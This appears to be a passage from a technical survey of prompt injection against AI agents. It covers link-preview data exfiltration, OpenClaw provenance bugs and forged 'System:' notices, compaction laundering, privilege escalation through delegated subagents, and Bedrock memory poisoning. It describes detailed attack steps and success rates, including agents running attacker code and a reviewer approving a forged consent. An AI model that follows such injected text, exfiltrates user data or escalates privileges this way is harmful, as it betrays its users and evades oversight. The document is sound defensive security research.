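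*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a much larger study, found far lower numbers. It searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the public archive Common Crawl for instructions to AI systems and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other search services brought the total to roughly 15,400. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and the headers a server sends with the page.

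The researchers then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. The models followed stray commands in the pages at most 8% of the time, a rate seen in smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The structure presumably helps a model tell a stray command from the page's content, but a link preview keeps little of it because the harness reduces the page to a few lines of text.

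Several differences could explain the gap between 8% and 88%. Most injections on the live web are crude. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% try to override the model's task directly, and that the most common pattern tells the model to forget its instructions and return random numbers. Many come from website owners who want to identify AI crawlers or keep them from using the content. The *Silent Egress* notice instead presented its request as a step towards a normal answer, and the model could follow it and still write the summary. Similar notes also worked better in Fisher's informal tests.

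The study also searched only for 3,963 known phrases, most of them variants of a few patterns such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. It would have missed a calm notice that avoids those phrases. Its results therefore give a good idea of how models treat the clumsy injections now on the web, but are much less useful for predicting how they would treat a careful one.

### A poisoned summary in Microsoft Copilot

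Instructions hidden in metadata have worked on a live product, Microsoft Copilot. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026), a security company's report, describes three vulnerabilities in Copilot. One let a crafted web page write the attacker's instructions into Copilot's permanent memory when Copilot summarised the page. The researchers had hidden the instructions in the page's metadata, according to Xakep's *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026), a report in a Russian security magazine.

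An injection through a preview can outlast the conversation in which it arrived, because Copilot could follow the stored instructions in later conversations as if they were its own notes about the user. The instructions could make it filter information, change its answers or forward results to someone else. They remained after a password change, and the user could remove them only by hand in the memory settings.

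Xakep reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the vulnerabilities in December 2025. Microsoft introduced the first protections in February 2026 and released full fixes on 18 August. The vulnerabilities affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and Varonis did not claim they worked in the business product. As in *Silent Egress*, the user asked for the summary, so this wasn't a fully automatic preview. The published accounts give no success rate.

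### How a preview delivers data without a click

An attacker can use a web address to move data from the assistant to his own server, because a browser that opens a page sends the full address to the website, and websites commonly log those requests. If the assistant appends a password to an address on the attacker's site, anyone who follows the link sends the attacker the password.

Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described a leak of this kind in Slack AI, the assistant built into the workplace chat app Slack. When a user asked for an API key they had stored in Slack, the assistant replied with an error message and a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, which leaked only if the user clicked the link.

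A link preview removes that last step. The full sequence runs as follows:

1. The assistant reads outside text that contains an injection.
2. It obeys, and writes a message with a link to the attacker's site. The address includes private data from the conversation or from anything else the assistant can access.
3. The harness posts the message in a chat app.
4. The app finds the link and requests the page to build a preview.
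5. The attacker reads the data in his server's log.

The address in the preview request carries the data, so the data can leave without the user clicking the link, and even before they see the message. The page's title and description play no part in this, and the preview can be an ordinary card with a title and a picture.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger described this route in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a 2024 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He posted a link to Slack through a simple program and found a visit from Slack's link-expanding bot in his web server's log. He then gave an example injection that tells a chatbot to print a link with the first message of the conversation attached. Slack would send that message to the outside server as soon as it unfurled the link. Rehberger added that an attacker could hide the data from the user with invisible characters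 (ASCII smuggling). Willison (2024) drew attention to the work the next day in a post of the same title and said he hadn't thought of this vulnerability before.

According to Slack documentation quoted by Rehberger, Slack unfurls all links in messages from both users and apps by default. A developer can stop automatic previews for an app's own messages by setting both `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false in each message the app sends. Links that people post themselves keep their previews. If the developer omits the settings, Slack's default applies.

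### PromptArmor's tests

By early 2026, many people were talking to AI agents through messaging apps. One popular agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that users run on their own machines and can connect to Telegram, Discord and other services. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, examines what happens when such agents write links. *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (The Hacker News, 2026) dates PromptArmor's finding to February.

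PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was exposed when it used Telegram with the default configuration. In the company's example log, a name and an API key arrived through a preview request. After the user added `linkPreview: false` to the Telegram section of OpenClaw's configuration file, the data no longer reached the test site.

PromptArmor also invited the public to try other combinations. Its test site recorded preview requests, the data they contained and the program that had made each request. Visitors could then report which agent and app they had used, and could also report combinations that produced no preview. Several of the combinations appear in the press coverage:

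- **Telegram or Discord with OpenClaw.** The Hacker News names both apps in its account of the attack.
- **Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio**, Microsoft's tool for building assistants. Apostol, in *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, lists it among the vulnerable combinations.
- **Slack with certain bots.** Apostol reports these as vulnerable too, without naming the bots.

The results identify apps that fetch links from an agent's messages, but they come from volunteers, so the number of reports depends on what people chose to test. They also cover only the last part of the attack, and PromptArmor gives no figure for how often an injection would get each agent to write the link. A combination on the vulnerable list is safe as long as the agent resists every injection, but the experiments in the previous section suggest that this is hard to count on.

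PromptArmor wants messaging apps to let developers control link previews, ideally for individual chats and channels. It wants agent developers to use that control or pass it on to their users. Slack's settings show that messaging apps can offer this control.

### Who makes the request?

In *Silent Egress*, the assistant's web tool contacted the attacker, and the harness could block the request. In the attack that Rehberger and PromptArmor describe, the messaging app makes the request, and Apostol notes that it comes from the app's server. A list of permitted domains on the assistant's web tool would therefore not block this request. Even an assistant without a web tool could leak data this way if it can read something private and post a message.

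The two routes can also be chained. A preview of the attacker's page brings in the instruction, the assistant replies with a link, and a second preview takes the data out. The user would only need to mention the first link. The published experiments test the two halves separately, so there is no success rate for the whole chain.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) addresses leaks through web addresses and mentions link previews as one way data could escape unnoticed. OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites, but decided that this would give users false alarms and that attackers could get around it with redirects.

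OpenAI's system checks the exact address against a collection of addresses that are already public, gathered by a separate web crawler with no access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if it is in that collection. Otherwise, the software directs ChatGPT to another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. An address that the model has just built to include a user's password will almost never be in the collection.

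This rule is sensible because it depends on where the address came from, not on whether its text looks secret. An address containing one piece of a split password fails the check, just as one containing the whole password does. The rule may still leave a narrow gap. An attacker could publish a harmless address for each letter in advance, then have the model open them in an order that spells out the secret. Each address would pass the check because it was already public.

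OpenAI also warns that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy. A public page can pass it and still have an injection in its description, so the check does not stop instructions from getting in through link previews. It also covers only what ChatGPT itself loads, so a bot that uses an OpenAI model but posts its answers in Slack still depends on Slack's preview settings.

Data can still leave a messaging app automatically when link previews are switched off. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) showed how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files and messages, could leak documents through images. The victim had uploaded a poisoned "skill", a file of instructions for the agent, and then asked for a recap of the week's work. The injected text said the agent needed a service to create document previews for the recap. The agent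 collected download links that open files without a login and put them in the addresses of images in a Teams message.

Willison (2026) points out in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. The images in the message came from an outside server, and when the user opened it, the app loaded them and sent the download links to the attacker. This made the permission risky, even though it looks harmless because the message goes only to the user.

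## How can a message pipeline present outside text as a system notice?

When a harness fetches a link preview, it has a record that the text came from a web page, but the source of a message is harder to track. An assistant that works through WhatsApp or Slack receives its owner's requests and other people's text through the same channel, and the record of where each piece came from (its *provenance*) can be lost before the text reaches the model. The harness may then label a stranger's words as the user's request or as a notice from the software itself. An attacker can exploit this mistake without forging a label, because the harness adds a real one to the attacker's text.

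OpenClaw, the open-source agent in PromptArmor's link-preview tests, is a well-documented example, because its developers publish both the code and their security advisories.

### From an email to the model

Suppose that someone runs OpenClaw on a server, talks to it through Telegram, and has a forwarding service pass on new emails. A shop sends an email. The forwarder delivers it to a *webhook*, a web address that lets one program send data to another. At this point the email is still a record with separate fields for the sender, subject and text. The harness can lose track of the sender in four places:

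1. It builds the prompt by joining strings. If it pastes the subject line into the standing instructions, the subject line becomes part of them.
2. It flattens structured objects, turning a record with separate fields into a line of text. The borders between the fields become ordinary characters, which the sender can type too.
3. It queues software events. If the email arrives while the agent is idle or busy, the harness stores an event and announces it later in a notice of its own, which may present the shop's words as the software's.
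4. It saves the conversation and loads it again later. If the saved copy has only a role for each message, the harness can't recover who wrote the text.

A harness can require a password from the forwarder and accept Telegram messages only from the owner's account, but these checks identify who delivered the text, not who wrote it. OpenClaw's documentation, *Prompt injection*, warns that even if only the owner can message the agent, the emails, attachments and pasted logs it reads can contain an attacker's instructions.

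### A channel topic in the system prompt

In the simplest case, OpenClaw could put a Slack channel's topic and description in the model's system prompt when its Slack integration was on, according to *CVE-2026-24764* (2026), an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. Anyone who could edit the topic could therefore add text to the part of the prompt that the model is trained to trust most. OpenClaw fixed the problem in version 2026.2.3.

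The channel topic tells an agent what the channel is for, so it was reasonable to include it somewhere in the agent's context. But the harness put it in the system prompt, which has real special tokens around it, and blocking fake tokens does nothing about text placed there.

Other developers evidently make this mistake too, since GitHub's code scanner has a rule for it. The rule, *System prompt injection*, searches for JavaScript code that puts user-controlled data into a system prompt or a tool's description. GitHub gives the flaw a security severity of 7.8 and advises developers to keep such data out of system prompts, developer prompts and tool descriptions.

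Outside text can also reach an assistant through a log file. According to GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.13 copied parts of some failed connection requests into their logs without cleaning or shortening them. A stranger who could reach the server could put instructions in a request, and a developer who later gave the log to an AI to diagnose a fault would also give it those instructions.

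### Contacts and locations without a marker

In June 2026, The Hacker News' *New attacks trick OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reported a flaw that Yohann Sillam of the security company Imperva had found in OpenClaw. The flaw came from the way OpenClaw flattened shared items into text. When the owner shared a contact with the agent, OpenClaw wrote the name and number into the prompt between angle brackets. It put markers around fetched web pages to identify them as untrusted outside content, but not around contacts, vCards (contact files) or shared locations.

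An attacker could put an angle bracket in a contact's name to make the contact appear to end early, so that the rest of the name looked like the owner's own message. In Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, the rest of the name was a request to install a program from the researchers' server and then check whether the phone number was French. The agent, which was using Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, ran the program, a harmless one that only created an empty file. The same method worked with the name in a vCard and the label on a location.

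The attack works only if the victim passes the contact to the agent, for example to look up a business. The victim would have little reason to be suspicious, because the messaging app displays only the beginning of a long name.

When Imperva hid a similar instruction in an image, the model didn't follow it. Imperva suggests that developers have trained models against image attacks, which are well known, but not against contact cards. The angle brackets may also explain the difference, because they made the instruction in the contact's name seem to come after the contact had ended, while an instruction in an image is still part of the image. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, and Imperva gives no success rates.

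Imperva observed similar patterns in other assistants, which it doesn't name. It points out that no standard governs how software should turn contacts and locations into text for a model, so each developer has to invent a format and can easily overlook a field.

### Trusted and untrusted metadata

OpenClaw responded in version 2026.4.23 by moving contact names, vCard fields and location labels into a separate channel for untrusted metadata. It already separated trusted from untrusted context, but the fields that Imperva exploited had bypassed this safeguard. *Research* (nazim, 2026), a developer's note posted on another project's site on 27 February, described how OpenClaw put trusted context in the system prompt and untrusted context in front of the user's message.

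The trusted part is a JSON block in the system prompt with values that the harness supplies, such as the messaging service and whether the chat is private. It sits next to an instruction that the model must never accept user text as metadata, even if the text looks like a message header.

Other people can choose the wording of names, group titles, quoted replies, details of forwarded messages and recent chat history. The harness puts this text in the user's message, in blocks it labels as untrusted. It writes the text as JSON, shortens long strings, and alters any characters that could end a block early.

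This prevents a sender's name from entering the system prompt or breaking out of its field. But the label "untrusted" is ordinary text in a user-role message, so it helps only if the model responds to it correctly. Tags that marked web content as untrusted made no difference to the small model in *Silent Egress*, although newer models may do better.

### Strangers' text in the "System:" channel

OpenClaw also has a queue of system events, which are short notices that the harness adds to a conversation when something happens outside it, such as a background task finishing. The model receives these notices under the label "System:".

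Another program can wake an OpenClaw agent by sending a message to a webhook called a wake hook. Until April 2026, the harness could place that message in the trusted "System:" channel instead of treating it as an untrusted event. OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), a database copy of OpenClaw's 9 April advisory, rates the flaw's severity 8.5 out of 10. CVELogic's *Authenticated `/hooks/wake` and mapped `wake` payloads*, another copy of the advisory, lists versions up to 2026.4.2 as affected and version 2026.4.8 as containing the fix.

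The other program had to authenticate first, so a stranger couldn't call the hook directly. But if the owner connects the hook to a mailbox or a monitoring service, a stranger's subject line can arrive in a request authenticated with that service's password. The documentation now tells owners to treat everything from hooks as untrusted, even when it comes from systems they control.

Similar flaws turned up elsewhere in the queue that month:

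- Output from less trusted background programs appeared in trusted events (GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) reproduces this advisory, also of 9 April).
- Agent hooks could turn unchecked outside input into trusted events, as GitLab's *GHSA-7g8c-cfr3-vqqr* (2026) records. The fix cleans the hooks' names and marks the events as untrusted, according to Corgea's *Agent hook events could enqueue trusted system events from unsanitized external input*.
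- Webhooks could start scheduled tasks whose output entered the main conversation as a trusted notice, because the code had left out the setting `trusted: false`. GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) reproduces the advisory of 25 April.

The code treated events as trusted by default, so programmers had to remember to turn trust off for each new source, which may be why the mistake kept coming back. With the opposite default, forgetting the setting would have left a genuine notice with less authority, but it would not have given any authority to a stranger's text.

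It's hard to tell how serious these flaws were. OpenClaw rated the scheduled-task flaw low-severity because a wrong label can strengthen an injection but doesn't bypass the login, the limits on tools or the sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs). That reasoning also seems to apply to the wake hook, despite its severity score of 8.5. In both cases, the danger depends on whether the model obeys the text and what its tools let it do.

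Labels can affect those permissions too. OpenClaw is supposed to withdraw the owner's privileges when an untrusted event wakes the agent. Until version 2026.4.14, its check missed webhook events, according to Corgea's *Heartbeat owner downgrade missed untrusted webhook wake events*. The harness could therefore correctly mark an event as untrusted and still run the agent with the owner's privileges.

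### The Post-Compaction Audit

In February 2026, an OpenClaw user asked for help in *Prompt Injection via Telegram pipeline* after their agent found a block headed "System: Post-Compaction Audit" inside a user message. It contained instructions to read WORKFLOW_AUTO.md to restore the agent's operating protocols after memory compaction. The agent judged the block to be fake and ignored it. It was the second such message that day, and the user suspected that someone was sending them through the email forwarder and Telegram. The accepted answer recommended limiting hooks more tightly and having a separate agent, with few tools, read untrusted content.

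OpenClaw's own code contained almost the same notice. After compressing a long conversation, the harness checked whether the agent had recently opened WORKFLOW_AUTO.md and a dated memory file. If not, it queued a warning titled "Post-Compaction Audit". The warning listed the unopened files, with a request to read them so that the agent's operating protocols would be "restored after memory compaction".

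The developers later removed the check. OpenClaw's *fix(security): remove post-compaction audit injection message* describes the warnings as fake system messages. They referred to a file called WORKFLOW_AUTO.md, which standard installations did not have, and gave a raw search pattern instead of the memory file's name. They also reached the model as user messages. Worse, they created a lasting route for prompt injection, because if an attacker managed to put a file with the right name in the agent's workspace, the harness would tell the agent to read it.

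The reported forgery was therefore probably OpenClaw's own message. The title, the file and much of the wording match, and a check for a file that normally doesn't exist would explain why the notice came back. But the code was public, so an attacker could have copied the notice from it.

The agent also couldn't have told whether the notice was genuine, because a good copy would have had the same role, label and wording. Ignoring the notice was the cautious choice, but the agent probably ignored its own harness by doing so. That did no harm here, but it could have if the notice had contained a safety rule. Obeying such notices is no better, because a developer who trains or instructs a model to act on system notices in user messages also teaches it to obey anyone who copies the format.

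### Notices in the user's turn elsewhere

Assistants other than OpenClaw do this too. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5*, a Spanish-language page with the English text of a system prompt from January 2026, tells Claude that Anthropic may add reminders to the end of a person's message, including one that helps Claude follow its instructions in long conversations. The prompt also warns that users can add text in tags and attribute it to Anthropic.

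Anthropic's solution is to promise never to send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions or asks it to act against its values, and to tell Claude to be cautious about any tagged text that does. Claude can apply this rule by looking at the reminder's content, without knowing who wrote it. But a forged notice can also ask for something that breaks no obvious rule, such as adding a link to the end of every reply, as the one on the lemon tart page does.

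Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, seems to extend the practice to tool output. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of its instructions, tells the model that user messages and tool results may include "system-reminder" tags with information from the system. A web page or file could contain the same tag, so the instruction makes forgery somewhat easier, although the prompt also tells the model to report suspected injections. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer apps but not for Claude Code, so the exact wording is uncertain.

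OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, puts its rules on file and network access in a developer message, and its notices about the current folder and the user's command-line shell in a user message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). This division is sensible because a forged user message that claims to grant new permissions conflicts with the developer message, which outranks it. A forged notice about the current folder would not conflict with the developer message, but it would usually do less damage.

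Notices in the user's turn can cause problems even without an attacker. In May 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that its agent had acted on messages they never sent, including one that chose option B from a list the agent had offered. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The editor sometimes added an instruction to continue an interrupted reply, even when the reply was complete. The model also repeated the tags that Cursor uses to mark a user's request, and because the software didn't escape them, the repeated text could look like a new request. Together, the bugs produced a loop that used up part of the user's quota. Staff later said that updates had made the false "continue" messages much less common, but that they were still tracking the fake user messages.

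### A proper role for genuine notices

Developers put notices near the end of the conversation partly to save money. A provider can store the processed beginning of a conversation and reuse it for the next request, but only if that beginning is unchanged. Changing the system prompt at the top forces the provider to reprocess everything after it.

Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a way to avoid that drawback without using the user role. A developer can add a message with the system role where a new instruction should take effect. Claude treats this message as coming from the operator and gives it priority over the user's messages. An outsider who can only write text in a user message or a tool result can't create a system message. Anthropic tells developers never to put tool output, retrieved documents or other third-party content in these messages.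 Doing so would repeat OpenClaw's mistake.

Anthropic recommends that the harness use a system message to pass on anything the user types while Claude is still working, with an introduction saying that it came from the user. A user who pastes in a stranger's email at that moment would put the stranger's words in a system message.

Giving a genuine notice the system role doesn't guarantee that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 will recognise it, because they also react to where it appears. Anthropic has trained these models to resist injections in tool results, and they may ignore a genuine system message that comes straight after a tool result. For these models, Anthropic advises developers to put the user's words at the end of the user message that contains the tool results, and to send software notices in a separate system message after it.

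### Forged message history

An attacker who can edit the saved conversation can insert invented replies and requests as separate messages, and the chat template gives each one a genuine label. The attacker therefore doesn't need to imitate a notice, whereas Chen and Yao had to fit their invented exchange inside a single user message.

This is possible because an application may send the model the entire conversation with every request, as Codex does. If the cooking app kept the conversation in the user's browser, the user could change it before sending it back, for example by adding a reply in which the assistant agrees to ignore the developer's rules. If the app loaded conversations from a shared database, anyone able to edit that database could do the same.

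*Trusted Message History*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, warns developers about two kinds of forged content. One is a false tool result, which an attacker could use to make the model treat a payment as complete or a file as safe.

The other kind bypasses the model. Normally the model generates a tool call and the harness runs it. In the Python version of Strands, if the last message in a supplied history contains a tool call, the agent runs that tool immediately, so whoever wrote the message chooses the tool and its settings. Training the model against prompt injection wouldn't help, because the tool runs before the model receives anything.

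Strands recommends that applications load only histories that they wrote themselves and stored where nobody else can change them. An application that must accept a history from outside should remove tool calls from the end until the last message contains none, because deleting one message can expose another tool call. This stops those calls from running immediately, but false results and injected text earlier in the history still reach the model.

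An application can record the wrong source for a message even when no outsider has tampered with the saved history. According to GitLab's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026), when one OpenClaw agent session sent a message to another, OpenClaw saved it with the role "user" and no note of its origin. The receiving model could then mistake another agent's words for direct instructions from the owner.

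## What happens to the source of a text when a conversation is compressed or rebuilt?

OpenClaw lost the source of a message because its code left out a field. Context compression can also lose the source, even when the code works as intended, because the harness replaces many messages from different sources with one summary. A harness can also rebuild a context without shortening it, for example when it hands part of a job to a second agent. Either way, a stranger's text can end up with more authority than it had when it arrived.

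### From a full context to a summary

Every model has a limit on the number of tokens it can take in, and a long conversation eventually reaches it. Compression has four steps:

1. The harness starts compressing when the conversation nears the limit. Some developers start much earlier for efficiency. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, cites reports of compression at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens.
2. The harness gives the older messages to a summarising model, often the same model that runs the assistant. Some harnesses pass on a list of messages with their roles intact. Others first flatten the list into one string, in which a plain label such as "[User]:" or "[Tool result]:" introduces each message.
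3. A prompt tells the model what to keep, usually the user's goals and instructions and the work done so far. Amazon's default prompt for its Bedrock agents adds that the summary must "NEVER forget any detail".
4. The harness removes the old messages from the context and puts the summary in their place.

When a conversation is compressed, the summary often returns in the user role. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compressions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the summary ended up where software looks for the user's latest request. The code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and LangChain, also returns the summary as a user message. The harness may then add its own notices, as OpenClaw did with its Post-Compaction Audit.

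### How a web page's sentence becomes the user's wish

Suppose that the user of the cooking app pastes in the lemon tart link and then spends an hour planning a dinner. The attacker has changed the page's description. After the praise for the tart, a new line begins with a plain user label and asks for a certain link at the end of every reply. If the harness flattens the conversation and keeps the line break, the sentence changes hands like this:

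| Stage | Where the sentence is | Who seems to have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Before compression | Inside a tool message | The web page |
| Input to the summariser | On its own line, with the same label as the user's real messages | The user |
| Summary | In a list of the user's wishes: "wants every reply to end with this link" | The user |
| After compression | Inside a message with the real user role | The user |

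Blocking fake special tokens doesn't stop this, because the forged label is ordinary text, and by the last step the chat template has put real special tokens around the summary.

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, measured how often summaries attribute injected text to the user in nine coding agents whose source code is public. He planted a line in tool output, forged to look like the user's standing approval for a command, and ran each harness's own summarising prompt 15 times across three models. An AI judge decided whether each summary recorded the approval as the user's. Among the harnesses that flatten the conversation, this happened in all 15 runs for pi, opencode and Aider, 14 for OpenHands and 13 for Cline. It happened in none of the runs for Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue, which keep the roles. Their summaries often included the command too, but attributed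 it to a document.

The attack depended mostly on the forged user label. In a separate test with pi's prompt, the planted text turned into a user instruction 87% of the time with the label and 6% without it. The lemon tart notice in its original form, which claims to come from the operator and has no user label, would therefore usually fail against pi. Dabirsiaghi ran the harnesses' real prompts on invented conversations and did not run most of the products. The rate also depends on the material, since another of his experiments with pi gave 67% to 69%.

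An agent doesn't always act on a forged approval in its summary. The agent downloaded and ran the attacker's program in five of five trials when the conversation was about 26,000 tokens long, and in two of five when it was about 263,000. The counts were the same when the user had actually given approval. In the longer conversation, the agent had apparently become more careful about running a downloaded program, without noticing that the approval was forged.

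In live sessions with pi, the attack worked about half the time. The agent often inspected the attacker's files and voiced doubts before compression, and when the summary included those doubts, they stopped the attack. The agent never ran a program that would have stolen passwords, even when the summary contained the forged approval. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the poisoned conversation in 10 of 18 attempts.

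### Data that needs no forged label

A harness that keeps the role labels when it passes a conversation to the summariser can still lose them afterwards, when it puts the summary into a user message. Fei and colleagues studied how this affects Progent, a program outside the model that reads the user's request, works out which actions the request requires and blocks all others.

In their example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user's question doesn't require one. The conversation then gets too long and is summarized, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

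A subtler attack uses a forged notice that contains no instruction, only a different account number from the one the user gave for the rent. When the user later asks to pay the rent, permissions based on a leading model's summary allow payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model writes the permissions and in 59% when another does. Permissions based on the user's own words never allow it.

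These figures come from a modified version of Progent. The original derives its permissions once per session, so a later summary can't change them, but the agent then completes only 12% of the user's later tasks. Fei and colleagues had it derive new permissions for each request, which raised the completion rate to 68% but also let the summary affect those permissions.

Fei and colleagues also prove that better summaries can't fully solve the problem. Take any program that reads only text, with no separate record of who wrote what. Let *p_L* be the probability that it permits a payment to the account in a genuine notice, and *p_A* the probability that it does so for a forged one. Then

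p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the program reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The proof is short. The program's chance of permitting the payment depends only on the text, so its average can't differ between the two cases by more than the texts themselves do. If the distance is 0.2, a program that accepts 90% of genuine notices must accept at least 70% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the genuine format perfectly, the program has to treat both alike.

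This fits what the researchers observed in summaries by leading models. The models usually flagged injected instructions, which look out of place in a bank record, but rarely flagged a false account number, which doesn't. It also explains how Codex can be safe in Dabirsiaghi's test, which counted summaries that attributed the attacker's words to the user, and exposed in this one. Even if a summary attributes nothing falsely to the user, a program that treats the whole summary as the user's request can permit the attacker's payment.

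### Instruction privilege escalation

Compression is only one occasion for rebuilding a context. In August 2026, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, described several others under the name *instruction privilege escalation*: the harness takes text that first reached the model as tool output and presents it again at user or system level. The new label is real, as it was in OpenClaw's event queue. The paper does not test compression, but covers these routes:

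- **Delegation.** The main agent passes a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. The subagent receives the task as a user message, even if the main agent copied it from a file.
- **Persistent goals and scheduled tasks.** The agent stores a prompt, and the harness sends it back later as a user message.
- **Custom subagents.** The attacker's text becomes part of a subagent's system prompt.
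- **Skills.** The harness loads an installed skill's description at system level and its body at user level. The paper describes this route without measuring it.

In one example of delegation, a code repository contained instructions for Codex, running GPT-5.5, to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. Codex inspected the server and refused. When the instructions were to delegate the job to a subagent instead, Codex did so, and the subagent started the server. The researchers then switched on automatic permission review, in which a separate model approves or blocks each risky action. The reviewer rated the action high-risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

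The main experiment tested six coding harnesses with 13 attack goals, such as stealing a service's key, deleting a database and installing a backdoor. The user always asked for help setting up a harmless to-do app. The attacker controlled only files in the repository, and the malicious code was readable Python. For comparison, the researchers tried three existing attacks that stay in tool output, including ChatInject's forged markers. Each attack had up to ten attempts per goal.

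Delegation achieved all 13 goals on all six harnesses. It also achieved all 13 with permission review on the three harnesses that offer it, where the older attacks achieved none. The table gives the results without review:

| Harness and model | Goals reached by the best older attack | Delegation, success per attempt | Openly malicious system prompt, goals reached | System prompt with hidden script, success per attempt |
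|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31.7% | 0 | 86.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 | 61.7% | 8 | 86.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 61.7% | 11 | 65.0% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 | 64.9% | 7 | 86.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 72.5% | 13 | 86.7% |

With review, delegation succeeded in 37.1% of attempts on Claude Code, 100% on Codex and 59.1% on Qwen Code. Most failures occurred when the main agent declined to delegate, before the text changed roles. Once a subagent received the task as a user message, the attack succeeded between 86.7% and 100% of the time.

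The attack still begins with the main agent following a request in a file, but the request is mild. Advice to delegate setup steps looks like the kind of README convention that OpenAI's rules let an agent follow. Claude Code treated an explicit order to delegate as suspicious, so the researchers listed the steps in one file and put general advice about delegating in another.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the user label. A subagent starts with a fresh context, so it hasn't read the suspicious file, and subagents often ran the script without inspecting it. The older attacks also used different wording. A cleaner test would give the subagent the same short task labelled as tool output. The reviewer's decision in the Codex example is better evidence, because the reviewer identified the danger and gave the supposed approval as its reason.

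For the system-level attack, the researchers first used delegation to run a script that replaced one of the harness's standard subagents with a malicious one of the same name. Installation succeeded in 46.2% of trials on Claude Code and between 76.9% and 100% on the other harnesses. By then the attacker had already run a program on the victim's machine, so the result is mainly about whether the attacker can keep access. The next time the user asked to start the app, the subagent was supposed to add malicious code to it.

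Claude Code refused every time the new system prompt openly contained the malicious code. When the prompt only told the subagent to call another script, and left it few steps to inspect that script, the attack achieved all 13 goals on every harness. With review, the success rate per attempt was between 61.9% and 76.5%. A system label therefore didn't make Opus 4.8 carry out harm it could recognise, but it did discourage the models from checking for it.

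The researchers also tested scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and goals in Codex, and reached all 13 objectives each time. The Claude Code tasks and the Codex goals ran without review because those harnesses don't send the stored prompt to the reviewer.

He et al. report no replies from the harness makers and propose no fix. Their diagnosis is that the harness drops the text's original source when it rebuilds the context. This suggests keeping a record of the source with the text, a defence discussed in a later section.

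### An attack on the summariser in Amazon Bedrock

An attacker can also aim injected text at the summarising model instead of the assistant. Lu and Chen of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 on an agent built with Amazon Bedrock. *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes the agent as a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with Amazon's default prompts.

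Bedrock agents can keep a memory of each user. When a session ends, a model summarises it, and the harness adds the summary to the system instructions of that user's later sessions. The summariser's prompt puts the conversation, including any web pages, between a pair of tags.

The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker persuaded the victim to give the assistant a link to a page about national parks. The page contained hidden text.
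2. The assistant fetched the page and answered normally. The hidden text had nothing to do with the user's question, so it didn't affect the answer.
3. When the session ended, the hidden text reached the summariser. A forged closing tag made the conversation seem to end early, so that the attacker's instructions looked like part of the summariser's own. A forged opening tag then introduced an invented exchange that repeated them.
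4. The summariser recorded the instructions under a made-up topic, "validation goal", and the harness saved them.
5. Days later, the victim came back to book a trip. The assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server in a web address.

The text began as tool output and gained authority twice, first when the summariser treated it as an instruction and again when it entered the assistant's system instructions under a genuine label. Someone watching only the first session would have seen nothing wrong.

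Unit 42 does not call this a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon told the researchers that Bedrock's own protections easily mitigate the problem, particularly the Guardrails filter with its prompt-attack policy. The researchers had left Guardrails off and agree that it can stop this attack. They give no success rate with or without it, so we can't tell from the demonstration how well the filter would handle a reworded page.

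### Promoted text and distorted text

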